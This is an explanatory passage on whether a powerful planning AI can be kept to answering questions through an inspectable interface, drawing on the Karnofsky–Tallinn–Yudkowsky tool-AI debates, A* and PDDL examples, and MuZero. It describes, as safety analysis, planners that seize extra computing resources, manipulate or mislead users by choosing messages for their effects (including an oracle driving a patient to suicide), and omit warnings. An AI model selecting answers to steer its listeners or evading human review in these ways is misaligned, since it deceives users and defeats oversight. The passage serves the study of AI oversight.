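# Can a planning AI be restricted to answering questions through an inspectable interface?

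## What a planning system does and what an interface could show

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a course of action. Given a description of the current situation, a list of available actions and a goal, a planning program works out a sequence of steps to reach the goal. Navigation software does this for road travel. A proposal from 2011 and 2012 would limit far more capable planners to the role navigation software has today, in which the program shows a plan and answers questions about it, and people decide what to do. Researchers still disagree about whether this would work, and much of the disagreement is about what people would actually see.

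A planner uses a model of the world to find a course of action that scores well on some objective. The world model predicts what would follow from an action, the objective is the quantity used to rank outcomes (such as distance or cost), and search generates candidate courses of action and compares them. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) gives a formal definition, in which a planning problem has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function δ: A × S → S × ℝ. The transition function is a minimal world model that takes an action and a state and returns the next state and the cost of reaching it. A plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ is a list of actions that turns the initial state into the goal state, and its cost c(π) is the sum of the costs of its steps. The definition does not require the planner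 to carry out any of these actions.

A tool AI computes and displays information or plans and leaves every action to people, whereas an agent carries out the actions it selects. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction in a 2012 critique of a research group working on AI risk. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his two short instruction sets, one for each kind of system. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person by reporting what A is, which intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would also score well.

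An oracle is a system whose only outputs are answers to questions, which need not be about plans ("Will this bridge hold?" is one example). A planning oracle is an oracle whose answers are plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), written on behalf of the group Karnofsky had criticised, used "planning oracle" for what Karnofsky had called tool AI. The three terms overlap but are not equivalent. "Tool" describes who acts, while "oracle" describes what the system outputs, so a program that redraws a map as its user drags a marker is a tool but not much of an oracle. Karnofsky resisted equating the two. He had seen "oracle" used both for an agent trapped in a box and for an agent built to want to answer helpfully, and he held that a tool has no wants of either kind.

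In current products, the difference between a tool and an agent often lies outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent as a general-purpose model connected to tools, such as memory and a web browser, by ordinary program code called a scaffold. Behind a plain chat window, the same model only produces text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) says that chatbots often do harm when people act on their outputs, for instance by running malicious code, whereas agents can do harm directly, for instance by hacking websites. Some recent definitions of "agent" are narrower than Karnofsky's. The one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes adapting over many uncertain steps with little or no human oversight, which would exclude a thermostat-like program that executes one computed action. The broader sense, a system that carries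 out what it selects, is the relevant one for the proposal.

### A route planner, step by step

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, described the search method A* (pronounced "A-star"), and Yudkowsky named it as the first thing he would try if he had to build something like Google Maps. For each place n the method keeps a number

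f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. At every step the program takes the waiting place with the smallest f and expands it, which means following each road out of it and updating the figures for the places at the other end. It stops when the place with the smallest f is the destination. For road distances a convenient estimate is the straight line, since no road can be shorter.

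A driver wants the shortest route from Ashby to Ford, two of six invented towns. The roads, in kilometres, are Ashby–Birch 5, Ashby–Colne 4, Birch–Dale 6, Birch–Ford 12, Colne–Dale 5, Colne–Elm 6, Dale–Ford 5 and Elm–Ford 8. The straight-line distances to Ford are 11 from Ashby, 7 from Birch, 9 from Colne, 4 from Dale and 6 from Elm.

| Step | Place taken | g + h = f | What changes | Still waiting, with f |
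|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ashby | 0 + 11 = 11 | Birch at 5 km, Colne at 4 km | Birch 12, Colne 13 |
| 2 | Birch | 5 + 7 = 12 | Dale at 11 km, Ford at 17 km | Colne 13, Dale 15, Ford 17 |
| 3 | Colne | 4 + 9 = 13 | Dale falls from 11 to 9 km, Elm at 10 km | Dale 13, Elm 16, Ford 17 |
| 4 | Dale | 9 + 4 = 13 | Ford falls from 17 to 14 km | Ford 14, Elm 16 |
| 5 | Ford | 14 + 0 = 14 | Destination, so the search stops | Elm 16 |

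The program expands Ashby, Birch, Colne and Dale and returns Ashby–Colne–Dale–Ford, 14 km. It found a complete 17 km route through Birch at step 2, but continued because the lower figures for Colne and Dale meant a shorter route was still possible. The other routes are Birch then Dale (16 km), Colne then Elm (18 km), and two roundabout ones of 27 and 30 km. The program never expands Elm because any route through it must be at least 16 km, 10 km of road plus 6 km of straight line. Hart and colleagues proved more generally that the method returns a shortest route whenever the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance.

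### Four things an interface could show

An inspectable interface lets people see and ask what a plan is, why the planner chose it, and what it would cause. The example suggests distinguishing between the plan, its predicted consequences, the reason the planner chose it over the alternatives, and the computation that found it.

The plan is four town names. Its predicted consequences are that the driver passes Colne at 4 km and Dale at 9 km, and arrives at 14 km. These predictions come from the world model, which here is the list of roads, and anyone with the same list can check them by adding three numbers. If a flood has closed the road from Colne to Dale but the list still shows it as open, the prediction is wrong no matter how well the search worked.

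Explaining why the chosen route won can require further planning. Suppose the driver wants to know why the route avoids Elm. "Because the Elm route is 18 km" is true, but the program never calculated that figure; it dropped Elm because of the lower bound of 16. To get the 18 km figure, someone has to force Elm into the route and plan again. More generally, according to *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a question of the form "why A rather than B?" usually has no answer until the system generates a hypothetical plan that includes B and leaves out A. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) sketched a procedure that runs the plan up to the disputed point, inserts the action the person prefers, and replans from there. They also found that the planner may undo the person's choice and return to its original plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid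 Systems* (2026) extends one such question-and-answer tool to hybrid domains, where quantities change continuously as well as in jumps.

Reasons can also lie far from the step they explain. Fox and colleagues describe an electricity network planner that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep supply within thermal limits at the evening peak, when the load leaves no slack for switching. The action would seem arbitrary to an operator who looked only at the afternoon.

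The table above shows the whole computation for six towns in five rows, which anyone can follow. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) reports that Dijkstra's algorithm scans an average of 9,326,696 junctions per query on a road network of Western Europe with 18.0 million junctions. Dijkstra's algorithm is A* with the estimate set to zero. The resulting route is still a list of roads that a driver can read. A plan can be readable even when the record of the search is too long to read, because the plan grows with the number of steps in it, while the record grows with the number of possibilities the program had to consider and drop.

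Better algorithms shorten the record but don't necessarily make it easier to read. On the same network, contraction hierarchies, a method that adds shortcut links to the map in advance, scan 280 junctions per query, and a method named CHASE scans 28. But both methods depend on preprocessing that takes minutes, and a person would have to follow that too to understand the whole computation. All three methods return exactly shortest routes, so the choice of method doesn't matter to someone who only needs to judge the route. Chakraborti and colleagues treat this as the basis for most work on explaining plans, since people who have the model of the problem can evaluate a solution without knowing how the program found it. Explanations of the algorithm itself help engineers debug it.

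That division works less well once the planner uses approximations. Programmers who find A* too slow often inflate the estimate h, which directs the search more strongly toward the goal but guarantees only a route within a known factor of the shortest length. If h is doubled in the example, Birch scores 5 + 14 = 19 and Colne 4 + 18 = 22, so the program expands Birch, reaches Ford with a score of 17, and returns the 17 km route without expanding Colne. The plan is readable and the predicted length is correct, but only the computation can explain the choice, because the 14 km route is better according to the map and the objective. Yudkowsky expected this to be the normal case for any general planner, whose answers would depend on both the objective and which plans the algorithm can easily reach.

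### When nobody wrote the search

All of this depends on a programmer having written the search. Even with the doubled estimate, an engineer can open the code, find the variable that holds g for Colne and see what happened. Fox and colleagues saw this as an advantage of classical planners, because at least the programmers understand how the program picks each action, whereas nobody could fully say why AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, selected a particular move. AlphaGo is a mixed case, because its programmers did write a tree search, but trained neural networks judged which moves and positions looked promising.

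A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training on examples. Suppose a developer trains one on millions of maps until it prints good routes. It might then contain something like a search, as some small networks apparently do, or a large stock of rules of thumb about road layouts, or a mixture that is hard to name. The developer can record every multiplication, so the computation is open in one sense, but the numbers in the record have no labels. None is marked as the distance to Colne, and there may be no such number. People can still read the plan. But unless the network has a separate world model that they can query, its predicted consequences are only further output, and the developer can't delete a road from an internal map without first finding the map. A person can ask the network for its reasons, but the same training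 also shaped how it answers.

Researchers use a few basic techniques to try to read a network's planning internals, the representations and computations that produce its plan. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. For the route network, a researcher would record the activity on many maps, train a probe to predict from it whether the route will pass through Colne, and test the probe on maps not used in training. Success shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it, because the information could be a by-product.

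A causal intervention tests that second point. The researcher changes the internal activity and checks whether the behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. If a certain pattern represents "go through Colne", erasing it should switch the route to Birch and leave unrelated routes unchanged.

A faithful explanation reports the causes that actually produced the output. In the doubled-estimate case, "I chose Birch because it gives the shortest route" would be unfaithful, but easy to catch because it is also false. An unfaithful explanation is harder to catch when everything it says about the world is true but its account of the choice is invented. If the rushed search had happened to find the 14 km route, "it is the shortest" would have passed any check against the map.

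### Three questions in one

Whether people can restrict a powerful planner to answering questions through such an interface comes down to three separate questions.

Keeping the Ashby program to answering questions is trivial for now because its only output is a screen. But a few lines of scaffold code would send its route straight to a self-driving car, and the owner may have good commercial reasons to add them.

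An answer steers when the system chooses it for what it will make the hearer do, rather than for being right. The route planner cannot do this because it has no model of its driver. A system whose world model includes people could. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen raises the possibility that an oracle's responses might manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions.

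People also need to see enough to judge the planner's answers. Chakraborti and colleagues trace the need for explanation to two gaps between users and the planner. Users have much less computing ability, and they may have a different model of the problem. Both gaps are small with a road map, where anyone can add 4, 5 and 5. They would be far wider for a plan to redesign a power grid, so even a planner that never acts and never steers could give its users an answer they have to take on trust.

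## The case for a planner that shows its plans and does not carry them out

Karnofsky favoured the tool because he distrusted the alternative. The Singularity Institute, which he was criticising, hoped to specify a goal so carefully that an AI far more capable than people could pursue it unsupervised and do good. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this, but his main intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that launching such a system would stake everything on an untested theory. He wanted people to be able to run the powerful part, look at what it produced, and change it before anything happened.

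Karnofsky modeled his proposal on Google Maps. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The program has no internal score that rises when someone follows its advice, so a misleading display would not raise its score. Karnofsky thought the same of Google Search, Siri, the chess engine Rybka and Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson spoke its answers on television, but its programmers could as easily have had it list its top candidates with their scores.

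In his two short instruction sets, the tool and the agent make the same calculation and differ only in the next step. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from that step, they can write a step that displays the chosen action instead of one that executes it. He argued that a tool has no wants, because calculating which action would maximise something is different from being instructed to maximise it.

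He also claimed that people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, since practically all software so far could run as a tool and software kept overtaking people in new domains. The claim rests on a point about design. He thought, though he was "not highly confident," that intelligence involves considering possible actions and scoring them before executing any. If so, programmers who can find those steps in the code can leave out the execution. Some routes to advanced AI, such as copying and enhancing a human mind as a black box, would not let programmers separate planning from execution, but they would not let them install a carefully designed goal either. That is a good answer to the Singularity Institute, though if AI were built this way, neither proposal would work.

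Karnofsky answered several objections that critics had already raised. Some thought that a powerful AI would have to come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably turn the program into an agent. Karnofsky saw no reason why programmers couldn't run such a process for a set number of rounds and get a new tool at the end. Others worried that a planner must act to collect data. He replied that a tool treats its data as fixed, and that if more data would help, it can display what it suggests collecting and why. He granted that people racing for power might build agents anyway, but he thought that anyone that reckless would also ignore careful goal design, so this danger called for security measures.

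### The program in the 2011 dialogue

A year earlier Karnofsky had argued all this out with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute. The exchange, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), began with a phone call and continued for six weeks by email. Karnofsky's first sketch of a program had two lines, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. Five days later he sent a fuller version. With shorter names and the lines numbered, it amounts to this:

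```
1  U = goal_from(user_request)
2  for each action a in the list A:
3      outcome = predict(a, D)
4      score = U(outcome)
5      if score > best_score:  best_score = score;  best_action = a
6  report(best_action)
```

Line 1 turns what the user typed into a scoring rule U. Karnofsky asked only for human-level skill at understanding what a speaker wants. For the driver going from Ashby to Ford, U could be the negative of the route's length, so that shorter routes score higher.

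Line 2 goes through a fixed list of possible actions. Line 3 predicts what would follow from each, using a body of data D that is also fixed and is larger than any person could process. Karnofsky thought prediction was the only function that would have to surpass what people and computers could already do. He pictured it as the human way of turning data into predictions, running on better hardware. Line 4 applies the scoring rule to the predicted outcome, and line 5 keeps the action if its score beats the best so far.

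On the invented road map, A contains six routes. Suppose the loop checks them in the order 17, 16, 14, 18, 27 and 30 km. It stores the first route, replaces it with the second and then the third, and keeps the third, Ashby–Colne–Dale–Ford, after checking the rest.

Line 6, the last line of the program, opens an interface like that of Google Maps instead of carrying out the action. The interface breaks the action into its component parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions. The user can then add constraints or change the goal and run the program again.

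The loop in lines 2 to 5 is a simplification that would be impractical in any real planner. With 20 available actions and plans of ten steps, A would have about ten trillion entries. A usable program has to skip most of them, as A* does.

Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him, and Tallinn named `predict`. He said that if a system could outthink people at everything, most of its ability would have to be in that function, so the function hid every potential problem. He asked what would stop it from seizing extra computing resources when someone posed a really hard question, such as whether a famous mathematical conjecture is true. Karnofsky replied that comparing courses of action requires estimating their consequences without performing them, as people do all the time. He saw `predict` as a formula that takes in one set of numbers and gives out another. That seems right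 for a function that programmers have written and understand, but less clearly so for one produced by training, because people may know its formula without knowing what it computes.

A reader of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed an ambiguity in the same line. `predict` could compute what would happen if people carried out the action, or what would happen if the program announced it. The two hardly differ on a road map, but they can differ a great deal when the world model includes the user, because under the second reading the program scores its announcements by their effects. Karnofsky's description fits the first reading, but the pseudocode allows either.

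Tallinn and Karnofsky agreed that the planner could be misused. Tallinn described a short "master" program that repeatedly asks the planner which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky agreed that his planner would be "an enormously dangerous entity", though he worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about somebody attaching such a loop. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks. His case therefore concerns harm that nobody asked for, and it depends on decent people being in charge.

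Near the end, Tallinn summed up the scenario he took Karnofsky to be defending, in which the first general AI would be a planner of this type, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build another type. He put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1% once he weighed further evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position. He attributed most of the remaining disagreement to philosophy and to intuitions about how people would use such a system, and little to computer science.

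### Fixed printing, with AIXI as the planner

Yudkowsky complained that "tool AI" sounded safe only because it was described in English, and that nobody had written down the mathematics. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky answered by restating his proposal in terms of AIXI, the most precisely specified AI design he knew of. AIXI, defined by Marcus Hutter, is an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations so far, gives shorter explanations more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so Karnofsky supposed that somebody had found an efficient approximation.

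His procedure has four stages.

1. Programmers write a program that computes an optimal policy, which is a rule giving an action for each situation. A fixed algorithm prints the policy in readable form. Another fixed algorithm uses AIXI's probabilities to answer questions such as "What will be its effect on the water supply?" The program contains no procedure for implementing the policy.
2. People run the program and examine the policy with these tools. If it looks destructive they adjust the program, for example by changing what it maximises, and go on until the policy looks both safe and desirable.
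3. They implement the policy by some means other than the AIXI agent.
4. They repeat the second and third stages until they are confident that the system reliably produces good policies. More automation may then make sense.

Karnofsky treated the display of plans as a way of earning trust, after which people might hand over some of the work. Similarly, he said reviewers could drop particular checks on data collection once experience had shown that those steps worked. A permanent restriction to answering questions is a stronger proposal than his.

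"Fixed" matters because a program can also choose its words by searching. Compare line 6 of the earlier program with this:

```
for each message m:
    score = U(predict(show m to the user, D))
show the message with the highest score
```

Both programs only put text on a screen, but the message-searching program is an agent that acts through the screen alone. Suppose the road from Colne to Dale is narrow, and the driver dislikes narrow roads enough to take the 17 km route through Birch if warned. A fixed printing routine lists the towns, the distances and the width of each road. Its output depends only on the route and the map, so the warning appears even if it makes the driver take the longer route. The message-searching program compares the drives that would follow from different descriptions, finds that leaving out the width leads to the shorter drive, and leaves it out. It does this because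 it scores messages by their results, so nobody has to program it to deceive.

A fixed display isn't selected to achieve anything, but it could still be useless. Somebody has to decide which of a policy's many effects to print, and Yudkowsky objected that explaining a plan well is itself an optimisation problem. He also pointed out that AIXI contains little that would be useful to print. Its explanations of the world are arbitrary programs, which could model the world in terms of atoms, cellular automata or anything else, and its plans are raw output signals. Karnofsky replied that he had chosen AIXI for its precision, not as an approach to follow. He accepted that computers can model the world in ways people don't recognise, but said programmers had met this problem before and repeatedly solved it.

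### What ordinary software suggests

Karnofsky again used Google Maps as his example. It doesn't reason the way its users do, and he would have learned nothing from a dump of its calculations. But it predicts real journeys well, and the route map shows what it predicts and roughly why. Developers make such programs by building something, studying it through an interface, and fixing what looks wrong. They seldom prove a program safe and useful before running it. Karnofsky thought their method was faster and safer, since developers find faults before anyone relies on the software. He asked why advanced AI should be any different.

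Karnofsky had reason to be wary of relying on a proof that an AI's goals are safe. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a contributor to the same forum, about cryptography, where researchers still publish security proofs that turn out to contain an error or rest on a bad formal definition of security. A proof about an AI's goals could fail in either way, and nobody has had decades to practise writing one.

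Yudkowsky's counterexample was the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 different algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it had made a given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that the winners had good interfaces for explaining predictions and had used them to make improvements. Neither gave evidence of what the winners had done.

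Another reader of the exchange named two kinds of software whose developers try to establish safety before running the whole program: cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation code. A broken cipher still scrambles messages, so its flaw can stay hidden until somebody attacks it, and a navigation error may first appear in flight. Trial and error works poorly when failures stay hidden or when the first one is a disaster.

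So the argument from ordinary software applies to powerful planners only as far as people can recognize a bad plan when they see it. A silly detour is easy to spot, but a faulty plan for a power grid may look much like a sound one, even to an engineer. The second stage of Karnofsky's procedure depends on telling the two apart before anyone implements a plan. It therefore matters what programmers build the planner from, because an interface can only display what those parts contain.

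### Planners built from readable parts

One current line of work builds planners that are much closer to Karnofsky's sketch than AIXI is. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, a notation in which people have stated planning problems since the late 1990s. One file describes the available actions, each with the conditions that must hold beforehand and the changes it makes. Another lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. For the road map, the only action needed is:

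```
(:action drive
   :parameters (?a ?b)
   :precondition (and (at ?a) (road ?a ?b))
   :effect (and (at ?b) (not (at ?a))))
```

A planning file might include the rule that a car can drive from a to b if it is at a and a road joins them, and that afterwards it is at b and no longer at a. Files of such rules are a world model that a person can read and correct line by line. But writing them takes expertise, which long kept most people from using the method.

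Large language models can now do much of the writing. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model turns an ordinary request into the two files and a conventional planner searches for a plan. A separate validation program reports errors, and other language-model modules use those reports to repair the files. Finally, a language model puts the plan into English.

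Validating a plan is simple. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) parses each action, tests its preconditions against the current state, and checks that the goal holds at the end. Given a plan to drive from Ashby to Colne and then straight to Ford, it would accept the first step, update the car's position to Colne, and reject the second step because the file lists no road from Colne to Ford. The check does not depend on how the planner found the plan.

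La Malfa and colleagues compared two language models planning alone with the same models inside their pipeline, on four sets of problems from the PlanBench benchmark. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

| Problem set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 in pipeline | Gemini-3-flash alone | Gemini-3-flash in pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
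| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated deceptive logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

GPT-5.4's gain is very large, but its baseline is oddly low. It averaged about 28% on its own, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, so its low scores may reflect its setup as much as its planning ability. Gemini-3-flash gained nothing because it already solved nearly every problem. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* tested nine older language models on five other PDDL domains and found a best success rate of 63.4%. The problems differ, so the two results don't establish a trend, but accuracy alone seems to be a weakening reason to add a conventional planner. The pipeline still provides a plan with an explicit statement of its assumptions and a mechanical check against them.

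A plan that passes the check can still fail if the files describe the problem incorrectly. A route over the flooded road from Colne to Dale, for example, would pass every test if the files still listed that road as open. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model's files describe the problem well enough to produce a working plan. Their system gives the model tools for writing, testing and repairing PDDL, starting from a description that names the actions but doesn't define their preconditions or effects. They ran each plan in a separate simulation that the system never saw while writing its files, and counted a success only if every action was possible and the goal held at the end.

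The system succeeded on 89.6% of 106 problems, some of which needed plans hundreds of steps long. Language models planning directly reached at most 74.5%, and the paper's adaptations of earlier translation methods reached 45.3%. A readable model can therefore be worse than no explicit model if it represents the wrong problem.

One of their examples involves moving coloured rings between pegs. Language models often produced plans that moved a ring while another ring lay on top of it. The description had left that rule to common sense, and such a plan would be valid under a PDDL file without the rule. Laule and colleagues added a second language model to check the plan against the English description for such violations. Requests can also be unclear from the start. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate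 the informal goals of video game testers. The occasional failures came from ambiguous wording and from things the formal description could not express.

These pipelines have a conventional search and a fixed checker in the middle, with language models at both ends. The model that translates the finished plan into English is not a fixed printing algorithm in Karnofsky's sense, because training shaped how it writes. For a route, a template can easily replace it, turning `drive ashby colne` into "Drive from Ashby to Colne" without any learning. But a plan of 557 steps, the longest in the PDDLCoder test, would be tedious to read in that form, and a summary brings back the question of who decides what to leave out. The formal plan is still available to anyone who wants to check the English against it.

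### Search over states nobody can read

A planner can have an explicit search and still lack a readable world model. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without any built-in rules for predicting the result of a move. It has three learned functions. The first converts the board or screen into a "hidden state", a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third estimates how good a hidden state is and which moves from it look promising. An ordinary tree search, written by programmers, uses these functions to explore 800 continuations for each move in the board games and 50 in the Atari games.

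An engineer can inspect much of this, including every sequence of moves in the tree, how often the search visited it and what value it received. The states between the moves are harder to inspect. Training adjusts them only to make the predictions of rewards, values and good moves accurate, and nothing requires them to encode the board in a form that anyone could recover. The search consults the real rules only for the current position, so deeper in the tree it can explore illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, and nothing in the states marks where this happens.

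The program has lines 2 to 5 of the 2011 pseudocode, but line 3 returns an outcome that only the scoring function can use. The interface could print "Colne, then Dale, then Ford, score 0.8", but it couldn't answer a question about the plan's effect on anything else, because the program never predicted effects in terms a person could ask about. This matters little in chess, where anyone can play out the moves on a real board. A plan for a power grid can't be tried out that way, so the only forecast available would be the unreadable one. The program keeps Karnofsky's separation of calculating from executing, but it lacks most of the transparency he expected to come with it.

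An obvious reply is to refuse to build planners this way and to require symbolic states, meaning lists of facts like `(at colne)`. A reader made a version of this reply in a comment on *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong's argument that badly designed summaries could make a tool as dangerous as an agent. The reader wrote that many AI systems of the day stored their knowledge in human-readable form, so people could debug their reasoning. Another commenter answered that nearly all the machine learning methods then in use, apart from a few simple ones, were harder to read than a basic spam filter. Requiring symbolic states still works as a design rule, because developers can choose a readable method even if most methods aren't readable.

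Symbolic states let people see what a planner predicts will happen, but they don't show why it ranks one outcome above another unless the scoring rule is also readable. AlphaGo, for example, searched over real Go positions, which people can read, but learned networks judged which positions were good.

They also greatly narrow the range of problems a planner can handle. Before the search begins, a person or a language model has to name every object and relation that could matter. PDDL has extensions for time, quantities, chance and incomplete information, yet Laule and colleagues confined their system to problems in which the planner can observe everything and the result of every action is certain. *TESS* (2026), which plans for agents in physical settings, reports that most methods combining language models with PDDL are largely confined to small classical problems and struggle when there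 are many objects. MuZero, by contrast, learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, without anyone having to list what they showed.

Yudkowsky planned to make a similar sacrifice in his own designs. In his replies under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he said he would keep some parts of an AI understandable to its programmers, partly by restricting the concepts it could use early on and partly by slowing it down so that people could monitor it. He expected this to account for perhaps 30% of the total trouble and thought it might be where his plans failed.

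## The objection that explaining a plan is itself an optimisation problem

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky's 2011 program named its hard parts, including the last line, `report(best_action)`, without describing them. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he listed four components he called "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet said how they work. The planner needs them to understand what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, find a good plan without trying every possible one, and explain the result.

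He argued that the builders of a planning oracle would face most of the problems the Singularity Institute already worked on, because an agent and a planning oracle would look much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both need a model of the world, for example, and some way to locate the user within it. He didn't argue that a planning oracle was impossible, or even that it was the wrong choice. He wanted specialists who could read a formal design and see how it would go wrong, and he thought "just make suggestions" was an English phrase used in place of a design. He also admitted that he had tried to say precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and had made little progress.

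### What happens before the report

An error in line 1, which turns the request into a scoring rule, carries through to everything that follows. If the driver asks for the quickest way to Ford and the rule counts only kilometres, the interface will accurately describe the shortest route instead. A driver might notice that mistake, but Yudkowsky thought that a badly phrased goal, given to a planner far more capable than people, could kill its users.

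Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue against Karnofsky's picture of human-style prediction running on better hardware. Anyone can work out exactly what a series of turns does to a cube, but nobody has a perfect measure of how far one position is from another. He said researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. To find such solutions, people studied the puzzle's structure and wrote code that searches differently from the way they natively plan. A planner that outdoes humanity at problems like this would therefore need to do original computer science and write its own programs. One commenter added that such a system seems more useful but also riskier than a chess program with a fixed search.

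This is a problem for the report function, because programmers write a fixed display for data they know about. If the planner has written itself a new search program, they may not know what to display. But the cube also supports Karnofsky in one respect, because a 20-move solution is very hard to find, but anyone can easily check it by making the turns and looking at the result.

### Deep Blue and the protein

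Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky imagined it recommending a pawn move, with a warning that any other move loses, and a user asking why. The true answer is a search tree of billions of possible continuations, with a numerical rating at the end of each. Printing the tree would be a faithful answer, but it wouldn't help the user. A short answer, such as "it protects the king", has to come from another process that selects the continuations that matter and a way to describe them to this user.

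Letting the user ask questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the user asks "why not take the bishop?", the program can reply with a line of play, perhaps ten moves long, that shows how the opponent could exploit the capture. The user can play it out on a board instead of reading billions of lines. But those ten moves show only one way the game could go, and the user has to trust the program about every alternative they didn't ask about.

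In Yudkowsky's other example, the user can't check even one line of the answer. The oracle outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can confirm by reading the sequence or reasoning about it that the protein will fold into the predicted shape. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, which might show that the prediction is right even if nobody understands why. Such a test is good enough for a protein, but less so for a plan that can't be properly tested until someone carries it out.

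These two examples apply to any planner that searches widely or works in a field where it predicts better than humans do, however it represents the world. They show that users of such a planner will often have to accept an incomplete explanation, but they don't show that the explanation will mislead them.

### When the score includes the listener

Yudkowsky expected users to tire of taking answers on faith and to add a requirement that plans be understandable. The program then needs a test of understanding, and the obvious test is whether the user ends up with correct beliefs. Let B(m) be what the user would believe after reading message m, and W(m) what would then happen in the world. The planner looks for the message with the highest value of

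match(B(m), W(m)).

W depends on m because people act on what they read. So the planner can raise the score either by bringing the user's beliefs closer to the facts or by changing the facts to fit those beliefs.

Viliam Bur, a commenter on the same forum, gave an example of how this can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that the patient will soon die, that nothing can prevent it, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The table lists Bur's message alongside two invented alternatives.

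| Message | What the patient does | Do events match the message? | Is the disease gone? | Is the patient better off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You will die soon, unavoidably." | Commits suicide | Yes | Yes, at no cost | No |
| "An operation would work, but it hurts." | Refuses out of fear | Yes | No | No |
| "An operation would work, and it is painless." | Has the operation | No | Yes, at a price | Yes |

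A rule that scores only accuracy gives the first two messages the same score, and if the planner breaks the tie by choosing the one that takes less work to produce, it sends the first. The word "unavoidably" was false, but comparing the prediction with what happened won't reveal that, because the patient did die. A rule that scores only the patient's outcome selects the third message, which is a lie. Yudkowsky added that a rule based on the user's happiness would create pressure to talk people into taking drugs.

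Requiring the planner to be accurate and also to produce a good outcome helps, because it then rejects the suicide message and the lie, and looks for a truthful message that the patient will accept, perhaps one that mentions how quickly the pain passes. A considerate doctor does much the same. But the planner is now choosing among true statements for their effect on the listener, so the result depends heavily on its rule for a good outcome, and the interface was supposed to protect people if they got that rule wrong.

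Another commenter suggested a way to keep the user's reaction from affecting a plan's score. The planner replaces the real user in its world model with a similar user who always does what it recommends, plans for that stand-in, and reports the plan to the real user. The planner gains nothing by deceiving the user, because the stand-in obeys regardless. A planner with Bur's crude goal might still recommend suicide, but it would do so openly, so the patient could see that the goal was wrong and would refuse.

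Programmers could also make "understandable" a fixed test, such as a limit of twenty steps drawn from an approved list of actions. Such a test contains no model of a reader, so the search does not optimise for an effect on the reader's beliefs. A commenter on Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* said the real distinction is whether a plan's score depends on how people would respond to seeing it, but thought it might be harder to say what makes a plan good once the score leaves those responses out. Even a short plan can be opaque. Armstrong expected the most efficient plan to be something like a sequence of commands to type, and a person could read every command without learning what they would do together.

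Yudkowsky's argument holds for any planner that searches over explanations and scores them by their effect on the reader. It doesn't show that every planner has to work that way, which would require a reason why a fixed routine could not explain the plan.

### Choosing which effects to mention

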